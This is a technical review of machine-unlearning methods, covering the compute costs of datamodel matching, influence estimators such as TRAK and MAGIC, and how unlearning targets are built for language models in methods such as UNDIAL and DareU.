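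Georgiev and colleagues leave this computation out because a developer does it once and can reuse the results for many requests. They add that papers on unlearning usually exclude precomputation, and cite the work of Izzo and colleagues on linear models. The precedent is weak, because in ridge regression the matrix inversion that fits the model also gives the quantities needed to predict the effect of a deletion, so precomputation takes about as much work as one training run, rather than 500. Later in the paper, Georgiev and colleagues write that the computation needed for estimation has to be taken into account in practice, and that the regression approach requires prohibitively large amounts of it except at small scale. *Ascent Fails to Forget* raises the same concern about the total computation. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million, and at that price 500 training runs would cost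 $50 billion.

The experiments on different forget sets support the defence better. A datamodel can be reused across requests, and the same collection gave good predictions for sets of 10 to 500 images, both random and related. The defence still depends on whether a developer would ever process enough requests.

The break-even point is measured in rounds of unlearning, not individual requests, because a single retraining run can remove everything requested since the last one. At one round a week, a company would need ten years to reach 526 rounds and about two centuries to reach 10,526. The company would normally replace the model long before then, and a new architecture or training set requires new datamodels.

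The size of the training set is another limit. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 526 requests for 100 images each would remove more than the whole set. At 10,526 requests, an average of five images per request would exhaust it. A larger training set would relax this limit, but on CIFAR-10, where DMM was tested most thoroughly, the method can make up for the computation it requires only if the requests are very small.

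### Repeated requests

Spreading the computation over many requests also assumes that the datamodels remain accurate as requests accumulate. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests, starting each time from models that had not unlearned anything. They suggest applying DMM again for each new request, but warn that after too many updates the model may have changed so much that the datamodels need recalibrating.

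The subtraction rule itself works for successive requests. The second request's target is the current output minus the weights of the second forget set. If fine-tuning hits every target exactly, two successive requests produce the same outputs as one request for both sets.

In practice fine-tuning leaves small errors, and each new target is computed from outputs that already contain them. Suppose the margin on some retained image drifts down by 0.05 with each request. Each new target includes the earlier drift, so the error is never corrected, and after 100 requests the margin is 5 too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would typically add up to about 0.5. A developer could limit the drift by storing the original model's logits on all the training images, which for CIFAR-10 is only half a million numbers. Each target would then be the stored output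 minus the weights of everything forgotten so far, and fine-tuning would correct the drift on the sampled images.

Stored outputs would not help if the datamodel weights became outdated, which can happen because an image may matter much more once similar ones are removed. In the earlier example of ten near-copies, the weights sum to only 0.06, although removing all ten lowers another image's margin by 3. If ten requests remove one copy each, the first nine targets are almost exactly right and the tenth is 2.9 too high. Re-estimating the datamodels after the ninth request would give the last copy a weight of about 3 and make the tenth target correct.

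Estimating the datamodels again after a deletion would take most of the original computation, because the developer could reuse hardly any of the old networks. Datamodels for the reduced training set need networks that never saw the forgotten images. Each old network trained on a random half of the data, so only about one in 1,024 would have seen none of ten deleted images. That leaves about 20 of the 20,000 networks, or one of the 1,000, so the developer would have to train a new collection.

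The compute per request therefore depends on how many requests one set of datamodels can serve. The table gives the average compute per request, measured in full retrainings and including 0.05 for fine-tuning. DMM saves compute only where the figure is below 1.

| Requests served before re-estimation | 1,000 networks | 20,000 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.05 | 100.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 10.05 |
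| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The DMM paper does not measure how long the datamodels stay accurate. The removal tests by Ilyas and colleagues give a rough guide. Their predictions remained strongly correlated with the true changes when they removed up to 10,240 images, about a fifth of CIFAR-10. Spread over 526 requests, that is about 19 images per request, so datamodels from 1,000 networks might just stay accurate for long enough if the requests were small. However, those tests measured effects only on test images and used networks retrained from scratch, not networks fine-tuned hundreds of times.

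If the predictor took less compute to build, it would matter much less how long the datamodels stay usable. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that even the most efficient attribution methods need at least about as much compute as training the original model once. If building the predictor took exactly one training run, DMM would recover that compute by the second request, because it avoids retraining for each one.

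## Cheaper predictors: projected gradients and metagradients

Calculus offers a way to estimate the effect of removing an example without training thousands of networks. Give each training example i an importance w_i that multiplies its loss during training, so that 1 means ordinary training and 0 leaves the example out. Any output of the trained model, such as a logit, is then a function f of all these numbers. Its first-order Taylor expansion around ordinary training is

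f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ_i g_i · (w_i − 1).

Here f(1) is the existing model's output, and g_i, the *influence* of example i, is the derivative of f with respect to w_i. Removing the forget set lowers its importances from 1 to 0, so the predicted output is f(1) minus the sum of g_i over the forget set. This is the datamodels' subtraction rule with g_i in place of β_i, so DMM needs no other change to use influences.

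A datamodel weight is the average effect of adding an example to a random half of the data, whereas an influence is the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the training loss, with all the others present, extrapolated linearly to zero weight. In the earlier two-example ridge regression, this extrapolation predicts 0.43 on the forgotten input, only a quarter of the way from the original model's 0.245 to the oracle's 0.961. In ridge regression, it always captures a fraction 1 − h of an example's effect on its own prediction, and h was 0.745 in that case. The extrapolation works well only for examples that have little effect on their own predictions.

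Near-copies also cause different errors in the datamodel and the expansion. In the earlier example with two copies, the datamodel was right about removing both but wrong about removing one. If each copy has an influence of about 0.2, the expansion correctly predicts a margin of 5.8 after removing one, but it predicts 5.6 after removing both, when the oracle's margin is 3.0.

### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to estimate influences from a handful of trained networks. It treats a trained network as a linear model in which the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights takes the place of the input. Training then resembles logistic regression, for which statisticians have a standard influence formula. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix that makes it much shorter while roughly preserving the inner products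 between gradients. Let φ(x) be the shortened gradient for input x, φ_i the one for training example i, and Φ the matrix of all the φ_i. The estimated influence of example i on x is

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i · (1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to example i's correct class. The first part is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, with less credit for directions that are common throughout the training set. The last factor reduces the influence of examples that the network already fits with confidence. TRAK averages these estimates over several networks trained on random subsets, or over checkpoints of a single run, to smooth out differences between random seeds. It then shrinks all the estimates slightly and sets the smallest to zero.

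The full logistic regression formula also has a denominator like the 1 − h in ridge regression. Park and colleagues left it out because it had little effect on the estimates, but their main tests used validation images, which have no influence on themselves. The denominator may matter more in unlearning, where self-weights are usually the largest.

On CIFAR-10 and a text classification task, TRAK matched the linear datamodeling scores of regression datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Georgiev and colleagues then ran DM-Direct and DMM with TRAK estimates that took about a thousandth of the compute of their regression datamodels. The KLoM scores were worse than with the regression datamodels but clearly better than those of all earlier unlearning methods given the same fine-tuning budget.

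Cutting the computation to a thousandth would reduce the 10,000 full trainings behind the main results to the equivalent of 10, so DMM would break even after 11 requests instead of 10,526.

### Differentiating through a training run

TRAK's linear model describes the network only at the end of training, whereas a *metagradient* accounts for the whole training process. It is the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the importance of each example. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) showed how to compute metagradients exactly for models with billions of weights trained for thousands of steps. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) applied the technique to data attribution in a method of the same name, which works as follows.

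1. Fix everything random about training, including the initial weights and the order of the examples.
2. Train the model normally and save the state after every step. The state consists of the network's weights and anything the optimizer keeps between steps, such as running averages of past gradients.
3. Choose one output and compute its derivative with respect to the final state.
4. Load the state from before the last step, along with the batch used in that step. Compute how much the importance of each example in the batch affected the output through this step, and add the result to that example's total.
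5. Use the chain rule to turn the derivative with respect to the state after the step into the derivative with respect to the state before it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each earlier training step, back to the start. The totals are the influences g_i.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. Training moves θ halfway towards example a, whose label is 4, and then halfway towards example b, whose label is 6, so θ goes from 0 to 2 to 4. Example b has an influence of 2 because it moved θ by 2 in the last step. Example a also moved θ by 2, but the later step halves any earlier change, so its influence is 1. Subtracting these influences from 4 correctly predicts an output of 2 without b and 3 without a. Without both examples, the prediction is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, but θ would have stayed at 0. If the examples have importances w_a and w_b, the exact output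 is 2w_a + 3w_b − w_a·w_b, and a first-order expansion cannot represent the product w_a·w_b.

Saving every state takes too much space for a large model. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved one. This works because the randomness is fixed. REPLAY divides the run into segments, then divides each segment again when the backward pass reaches it. For a run of 2,000 steps, dividing into 13 parts at each of three levels requires roughly 40 saved states and about four runs' worth of training steps. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), the first open-source library to include MAGIC, added a variant that reruns fewer steps but saves a number of states proportional to the square root of the run's length.

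### Predicting one run instead of the average

Regression datamodels and TRAK predict the average output over many random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any such prediction into two parts. One is the squared distance between the prediction and the average output, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variance of the output across seeds, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed removes this variance, and the task becomes predicting what the model from one particular run would have output if it had been trained without certain examples. Ilyas and Engstrom call this *single-model data attribution*.

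With single-model attribution, the unlearning target comes from an oracle that is the model's twin: it has the same initial weights and the same sequence of batches but leaves out the forgotten examples. Suppose two original models give a forgotten image margins of 8 and 6, and their twins give it 3 and 4. The average drop is 3.5, so an accurate datamodel sets the targets at 4.5 and 2.5, while single-model attribution sets them at 3 and 4. Both pairs have the correct average of 3.5, but the datamodel targets keep the original models' wider spread. Unlearning does not require a model to match its own twin, but targets from the twins would correct that spread.

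The disadvantage is that the influences apply to only one model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic and ranked blocks of training text by influence. When they changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks were almost unrelated to the original ones, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. To use MAGIC for unlearning, a developer therefore needs to be able to replay the exact run that produced the deployed model. Quirke and colleagues note that when a model is released without its training checkpoints, such methods can attribute only later fine-tuning. Averaging the influences over several seeds would give conventional predictions of the average oracle, but each seed requires more compute.

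### How accurate MAGIC is

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the resulting losses on test examples with the predictions. When they removed 1% of the data, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions by training a small set of added weights. The baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence method that approximates the curvature of the loss), scored at most about 0.25 on the ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

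Quirke and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Across 50 test passages and 400 retrained models, MAGIC scored 0.98 and EK-FAC 0.26. SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and approximates the derivative within each, scored 0.39. However, when Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a full training run of an 86-million-parameter language model, its scores were only about 0.2.

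The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 probably overstates how much MAGIC would improve unlearning, because TRAK averages over seeds by design, while this test measures how one specific run would respond. TRAK's predictions were also good enough for DMM to beat the earlier unlearning methods. But these scores may understate how much the scale of the predictions matters, since a prediction with the wrong scale is a wrong target for unlearning. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions before plotting them because their order of magnitude was wrong, whereas MAGIC's matched the true losses without adjustment.

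MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its linear approximation gets worse further from the point where it is exact. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), MAGIC scored 0.91 on a differently trained ResNet-9 when 1% of CIFAR-10 was removed and 0.78 when 5% was. One per cent is 500 images, the size of the largest forget sets in the DMM experiments, so typical unlearning requests are small enough for MAGIC to stay accurate.

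But these removals were random, and the researchers predicted outputs for examples that were not in the training set. Unlearning requires predicting the model's outputs on the forgotten images themselves, whose self-influence is large, and many requests concern groups of related images. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that adding up separate influences may fail for closely related examples, and that more computation cannot reduce the error.

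Gunn's alternative also estimates the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, such as the product in the two-example model. It runs training with short polynomials in place of ordinary numbers, which gives the higher derivatives in random directions, and nobody has to choose the outputs of interest in advance. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the terms of the expansion shrink fast enough, but has checked this condition only on a tiny language model. The computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as much.

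### Training has to be smooth

A derivative is useful for prediction only if it stays roughly constant as the importances change. For example, if lowering an example's importance by 1% changes an output by some amount, lowering it by 2% should change the output by about twice as much. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often does not meet this condition and produces metagradients that are infinite or unhelpful.

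They tried variations on ResNet-9 training and measured how consistently the final weights responded to small changes in the data. The response was more consistent when they widened the layers, scaled down the network's final outputs, or moved batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals inside the network) before the nonlinear functions instead of after them. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside the square root in the optimizer's update rule to stop the derivatives from growing too large.

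A simpler workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The influences then exclude whatever the model learned in those steps, which is a problem if any of them used an example that later has to be forgotten. Ilyas and Engstrom's ResNet-9 trained for only 600 steps, so a few hundred would be a large part of the run. In either case, the developer has to plan for unlearning before training the model.

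### The cost of each target

One backward pass of MAGIC computes the influence of every training example on a single output. These influences apply to any forget set, but each additional output requires another pass. Each pass takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the model. For one output of a CIFAR-10 network, that is about 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. With many outputs, MAGIC is slower, because TRAK and EK-FAC take roughly the same time for any number of outputs.

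Unlearning requires predicting many outputs. Predicting a hundred targets takes 300 to 500 training runs, whereas a single run would produce a true oracle. For the 21,000 logits in the earlier CIFAR-10 fine-tuning sample, the full procedure would take 63,000 to 105,000 training runs, several times more than the regression datamodels require.

MAGIC in its original form takes more compute than retraining, however many requests it serves. Every request includes at least one forgotten image that needs its own target, and computing even one of that image's logits takes more compute than retraining does. Datamodels benefit from serving many requests because a target for a new image requires only new regressions, whereas MAGIC requires new backward passes.

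### MAGE and SPELL

Chen and colleagues looked for a way to share passes between outputs. The influences form a table with one row per output and one column per training example. MAGIC computes one row per pass. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from a weighted sum of outputs returns the same weighted sum of their rows. If the rows resemble one another, a few such sums may contain most of the information in the table.

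Suppose two outputs have the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and one pass measures their sum, (9, 3). A *forward-mode* pass, which carries a change in the importances forwards through training, then gives the inner product of each unknown row with this sum. These inner products are 30 and 60, and the squared length of the sum is 90, so the estimates are one third and two thirds of (9, 3), which match the rows exactly. Chen and colleagues credit Gunn with observing that one forward pass gives these inner products for all the outputs at once. If the rows were instead (3, 1) and (−1, 3), which are at right angles, the same procedure would wrongly estimate both as (1, 2).

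The two methods measure different sums. MAGE uses the gradients of the outputs at the end of training to select sums that should capture as much as possible of the table's total squared size. The outputs with the largest influences dominate this total. SPELL starts the same way, then uses its estimates of each row's length to give every output equal importance, which suits the linear datamodeling score better.

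Chen and colleagues tested both on a ResNet-9 with CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of simple children's stories. The table shows the results for 500 outputs, each the loss on a held-out image or on the next token after a held-out passage. The error is the size of the difference between the estimated and exact tables, divided by the size of the exact table. The score is the linear datamodeling score with 1% of the data removed.

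| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 score | Language model error | Language model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 50 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Random sums | 100 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 |

Among the methods that need less compute, MAGE has the lowest error and SPELL has the highest score. SPELL achieves about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the passes. MAGE can have both a low error and a low score because the rows differ enormously in length. In a larger CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 images, the quarter of images with the largest influences accounted for 99.2% of the table's squared size. With 500 passes, MAGE scored 0.92 on those images and SPELL scored 0.76. On the quarter with the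 smallest influences, MAGE scored 0.35 and SPELL scored 0.59.

For DMM, SPELL's scores are probably the better guide. Chen and colleagues measured influences on the loss, which hardly changes when a network is very confident. At 99.99% confidence, an example's influence on the loss is 10,000 times smaller than its influence on the margin. So the small influences on the loss that MAGE neglects may correspond to large changes in the outputs that DMM has to match.

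Self-influence is probably also hard to recover, because an image's influence on itself appears only in its own row. In the extreme case where each of 100 forgotten images influences only its own output, 20 passes would recover on average just a fifth of each self-influence. The targets would then stay too close to the original outputs, and the model would forget too little. The experiments do not test this, because held-out images and passages have no self-influence.

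Even without this difficulty, 100 backward passes take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs, and the forward passes add more. This is close to the 500 full training runs needed for regression datamodels from 1,000 networks, and far more than the 10 or so needed for TRAK.

No one appears to have published a run of DMM with metagradient predictions. Ilyas and Engstrom hope for near-perfect unlearning as an application, and Chen and colleagues cite unlearning as a motivation, but neither paper reports an unlearning experiment. A full test with KLoM would take a lot of compute because it compares a hundred unlearned models, each of which needs its own influences. At 15 minutes per output, the ten logits of ten forgotten images would take about 2,500 processor-hours across the hundred models, before counting any retained images.

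## What a target is for a generative language model

A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten logits per image, and even with ten, most predictors needed a lot of compute. A language model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position in a text. A forget set of 100 documents with 500 tokens each has 50,000 positions, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it has 2.5 billion target logits, compared with 1,000 for 100 CIFAR-10 images. Adding 20 retained documents for each forgotten one, the ratio in the earlier CIFAR-10 example, raises the total to 52.5 billion.

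*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, also defines the task by comparison with a retrained model's outputs. The fine-tuning step carries over to language models too. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* trained a language model for 1,000 steps, and an oracle for 1,000 steps on data in which extra English web text replaced the forget set. Fine-tuning the first model on the oracle's next-token probabilities made it agree with the oracle almost perfectly on both the forget and retain sets. These targets were true oracle outputs, and language models still lack a way to predict them.

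All the predictors described so far are hard to apply to billions of outputs. For regression datamodels, one network's logits on the hundred documents take up 5 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the logits of 20,000 networks take up 100 terabytes, and the method then has to fit 2.5 billion regressions. TRAK needs a gradient for each logit, and each gradient has to go back through the preceding text, which averages about 250 tokens, so the total is over 600 billion tokens. MAGIC needs a backward pass through the whole training run for each logit.

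Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that attributing every logit would take too much computation for language modelling, or even for the full ImageNet with its many classes, and that scaling up their method will need additional techniques. All their experiments with neural networks use image classifiers, and no one appears to have published a run of DMM on a generative language model.

### Predicting fewer numbers

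Many of the 2.5 billion logits are redundant. A language model computes all the logits at a position by multiplying one list of internal numbers, typically a few thousand long, by a matrix. If retraining left that matrix unchanged, it would be enough to predict the internal numbers, and there would be roughly a tenth as many values to predict. But networks that start from different random weights arrange their internal numbers differently, so averaging those numbers over many networks gives a meaningless result. Only a method that follows a single training run, as MAGIC does, could predict them.

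Larger savings require giving up part of the target.

| What the developer predicts | Predictions for 100 documents | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Every logit | 2.5 billion | Nothing |
| Twenty logits at each position | 1 million | The rest of the vocabulary |
| The probability of the token in the text | 50,000 | Which other tokens gain probability |
| The loss on each document | 100 | Which positions change, and which tokens gain probability |

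Attribution studies of language models mostly predict losses already, so the last row is the easiest to try. A developer could fine-tune the model until its loss on each document equals the predicted loss, penalizing errors in either direction to prevent overshooting. If a document has 500 tokens, of which 20 are names, and the oracle's loss is higher by 3 on each name and the same everywhere else, the total loss should rise by 60. A model could also reach that total by raising its loss by 0.12 on every token, but it would still give 84% probability to a name it used to give 95%, and it would be slightly worse at ordinary English.

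Predicting the probability of each token in the text fixes the first of these faults, because names and ordinary words get separate targets. It still does not determine what the model should write in place of a name. Suppose the forget set has a sentence about an invented composer born in Lyon, and the vocabulary has only five tokens.

| Next token after "born in" | Original model | Oracle | Gibberish model |
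|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Paris | 5% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Madrid | 3% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Turin | 1.9% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| keen | 0.1% | 0.1% | 94.7% |

The oracle and the gibberish model both give "Lyon" a probability of 5%, so both have a loss of 3.0 on this token. An objective that uses only the observed token has the same value and a zero gradient for both models. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 5.5, so a target for the whole distribution would clearly distinguish them.

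A developer can fill the gap by assuming that the other tokens keep their original proportions, so that one predicted number per position is enough to produce a complete target. Scaling the other tokens up to a total of 95% gives Paris 47.5%, Madrid 28.5%, Turin 18% and "keen" just under 1%, which is within 0.01 of the oracle in KL divergence. This is equivalent to subtracting 5.14 from the logit of "Lyon" and leaving the other logits unchanged.

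The assumption fails where the second most likely token also comes from the forgotten text. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Llama 2 puts almost all its probability on "Ron" and "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" makes "Hermione" the most likely token.

Predicting twenty logits per position would handle this case, since both names are on the list and each gets its own prediction, but the list might omit important tokens elsewhere. At another prompt in the same paper, the original model split all its probability between "D" and "McG", presumably the beginnings of Dumbledore and McGonagall. After 40 steps of the paper's unlearning method, both were at zero and the probability had spread over many other first letters. No one trained an oracle for that prompt, but a model never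 trained on the books would probably also favour tokens that the original model ranks very low, and a list of the original model's top twenty tokens would miss them. Even a good list would require a million predictions, almost 50 times the 21,000 in the CIFAR-10 example.

### Retraining something smaller

Another way to save computation is to keep the same number of targets but use less computation to train each retrained model. One option is to limit unlearning to the last stage of training. Most firms fine-tune a pretrained model on a few thousand examples of their own, and a deletion request may concern only those examples. The oracle is then the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the retain set.

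Lu and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one processor to produce such an oracle for Llama 2 on TOFU. Training 1,000 networks on half the data each would therefore take about 190 hours, which is feasible for many laboratories. But a developer who can retrain in 20 minutes has little reason to use unlearning, because it would take hundreds of requests to recover the 190 hours spent on training. The restriction also changes what unlearning means. If the forgotten text was also in the pretraining data, the oracle retains it, and so does a model that matches the oracle perfectly. The setting is most useful for research, because researchers can check the predictions against true oracles.

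The other option is to train a small language model on the full data once, then retrain it without the forget set for each unlearning request. The target at each position is the large model's logits plus the change in the small model's logits. A forward pass produces all the logits at once, so vocabulary size hardly affects the compute needed. If training the small model takes 1% of the compute used to train the large one, each request also takes 1%, plus the compute for fine-tuning.

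The transfer assumes that removing the data affects both models alike, which is not true for memorised text. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that the share of training data an attacker can extract grows with model size. Suppose the small model gives a name a probability of 30% before retraining and 10% after, while the large model gives it 95% before and would give it 10% after. The small model's log-odds fall by 1.35. Applying the same shift to the large model gives a target of 83%, far above the correct 10%. The error would be greatest on passages that only the large model has memorised, which are often the reason for the unlearning request.

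### Generic predictions

Some developers have made the targets by hand instead of predicting them. The simplest such target is a refusal. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know", the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell to 2.8 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for the retrained model. A retrained model does not refuse, because nothing in its training marks those questions as ones to refuse. Lu and colleagues add that refusals reveal whose data a developer has removed.

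Eldan and Russinovich asked, for every token of the Harry Potter books, what a model that had not read them would have predicted. They called the answer the *generic prediction* and built it from two ingredients. The first relies on the fact that training a model further on the books is easy. They did this to Llama 2 to get a "reinforced" model, then moved the original logits in the opposite direction:

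v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline).

Each v is the list of logits at one position, and α was 5. Because of the maximum, the formula lowers only the logits that rose during the extra training. For example, the logits of "Ron", "Hermione" and "her" might be 10, 9 and 6 in the baseline and 11, 10.5 and 5.8 in the reinforced model. The generic logits would then be 5, 1.5 and 6, making "her" the most likely token.

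This works only if extra training raises the logit of every name. If the reinforced model uses the plot to predict that Hermione comes next, its logits might be 9.8 for "Ron" and 10.2 for "Hermione". In the target, the logit for "Ron" then stays at 10 and the logit for "Hermione" drops to 3, so the target favours "Ron" more than before. Used alone, this method had little effect, and the model still named Harry's friends.

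For the other ingredient, GPT-4 listed expressions specific to the books and suggested a neutral replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry", producing a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. The researchers replaced these expressions in the books, ran the original model on the altered text, and used its predictions as targets for the unaltered text. If the original model continues "Jon studies" with "at the local school", the model being trained learns to continue "Harry Potter studies" in the same way. In the final method, the logits on the altered text replace v_baseline in the formula, and the training label is the token with the highest generic logit.

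Fine-tuning took one to two processor-hours, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining Llama 2. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and accuracy on common benchmarks fell by up to about 2.6 percentage points. Replacing names without the reinforced model could lower the familiarity score as much, but it reduced benchmark accuracy more.

A familiarity score near zero is poor evidence that the unlearned model is close to the oracle, because a model never trained on the novels would still have been trained on encyclopaedia entries, reviews and news about them, and would be able to identify Harry Potter. The unlearned model called him "a British actor, writer, and director". Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their method may remove related material such as the Wikipedia article, and suggest training the model on it again afterwards.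 They also added a million tokens of synthetic discussions and articles about the books to the text to be forgotten, which moves the target further from a model trained on everything except the books.

Using a single token as the label also discards information. An oracle that gives Paris a probability of 45% and Madrid 30% would produce the label "Paris", and training on that label pushes the probability of Paris towards 100%. Something like this may have happened with "Harry Potter studies", where the probability of "the" as the next token rose from 9% to 57% in 120 steps, though no one can know the right figure without an oracle.

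Replacing names also creates contradictions. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the method would teach the model to end with "Jon" instead of the second "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich reduced the problem by leaving repeated names out of the loss and lowering the logits of replacements that had already occurred.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, traced such problems to the design of the target. To forget the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they substitute several other people's names, prompt the original model to use what it learned about each one, and average the resulting next-token distributions. Before averaging, they move any probability on the substitute's name back to "Wattenbach", so that the text does not switch to another name partway through a passage. They then train the student to match the full averaged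 distribution, using KL divergence. They found that averaging gave a steadier target and fewer invented facts than a single substitute.

The average approximates what the model would write if the facts about Wattenbach were those of a random person. An oracle, by contrast, would still predict a German birthplace from his German name, and it would use whatever the retained data contains about him. Liu and colleagues also want the model to avoid fabrication, whereas the retrained TOFU model invented a book title when it lacked the answer. They treat such aims as competing with closeness to the retrained model, and their method has a setting that adjusts the balance between them.

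### Adjusted logits

UNDIAL, the method of Dong and colleagues, needs no dictionary or second model. For each token x_t of the text to be forgotten, it takes the original model's logits and subtracts a constant γ from the logit of x_t:

adjusted logits = original logits − γ · e(x_t),

where e(x_t) is a list with a one for the token x_t and zeros for all the others. The model then trains towards the resulting probabilities by cross-entropy. Because this target is fixed, training does not collapse as it does under gradient ascent.

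This is the same subtraction that turned a predicted probability for "Lyon" into a full target, except that the 5.14 subtracted there came from the oracle, while γ is the same for every token. With γ = 3, "Lyon" falls from 90% to 31%, and with γ = 10 to 0.04%, while the oracle gives it 5%. The original model and the oracle both give 99% to a word like "of" in a common phrase, so the correct subtraction is zero, but γ = 3 lowers the word to 83% and γ = 10 to less than 0.5%. Choosing γ therefore runs into the same problem of missing targets as choosing the stopping time. A predictor of observed-token probabilities could supply a separate γ for each position, but this would require 50,000 predictions per hundred documents.

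Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo, a small open language model with 125 million parameters, using passages it had memorised. The extraction score measures the three-token overlap between the model's continuations and the memorised text. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human text, and higher values are better.

| Model | Extraction score | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 |
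| NPO, weaker setting | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

At mild settings, NPO and UNDIAL do about equally well. At stronger ones, NPO's text becomes incoherent, while UNDIAL's gets worse but remains usable. The last two rows are nearly the same because subtracting 10 already brings the probability of most tokens close to zero, so subtracting 30 hardly changes the target. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, rose from 17 to about 65 in both rows, which is consistent with a uniform γ damaging the prediction of ordinary words. A variant that trains only on nouns and named entities kept more fluency at the same level of extraction, which also fits because an oracle is most likely to differ from the original model on these tokens.

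The GPT-Neo experiment has no retrained model, so it cannot show which γ is right. For Llama 2, Dong and colleagues measured the KL divergence from reference models that come with MUSE, a benchmark of BBC News articles. UNDIAL's distance stabilized at every setting they tried, while gradient ascent and NPO diverged. Values of γ from 2 to 8 ended at similar distances on the forget set, but larger values did more harm on the retain set. When unlearning requests arrived one after another, UNDIAL's score on retained knowledge stayed above 0.4, while the other methods' scores dropped almost to zero.

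### Lowering an attribution score

Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, scores the model's own answers by how likely they are to derive from the forget set, then trains the model to lower those scores, without using predicted outputs. They argue that this solves the problem of missing targets, because the correct score after unlearning is zero for every example.

Lu and colleagues divide the training data among several owners and train a small language model as a classifier to predict which owner's data a piece of text came from. This is a different kind of attribution from a datamodel's. Unlearning then has four steps.

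1. The model answers a question from the forget set.
2. The classifier reads the answer in growing portions and gives the probability s that it came from the owner who wants the data removed.
3. The reward is ln(1 − s) / 1.05, cut off at −1. A score of 0.1 costs 0.1, a score of 0.5 costs 0.66, and everything above 0.65 costs the full 1.
4. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes answers with better rewards more likely and limits the size of each change.

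A second loss keeps the model's probabilities on the retain set close to their original values. The number of logits no longer matters, because the method needs only a few scores per answer and no retrained networks.

The table compares DareU with retraining on 400 TOFU questions and on 400 abstracts from one category of scientific papers. Each score is the overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100, and DareU aims to match the retrained model's scores in both halves of the table.

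| Model and data | Forget set: original | Forget set: retrained | Forget set: DareU | Retain set: retrained | Retain set: DareU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, TOFU | 90.8 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 91.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3, TOFU | 84.8 | 37.5 | 46.5 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama 2, abstracts | 82.5 | 17.2 | 45.6 | 90.8 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3, abstracts | 77.9 | 17.0 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 65.9 |

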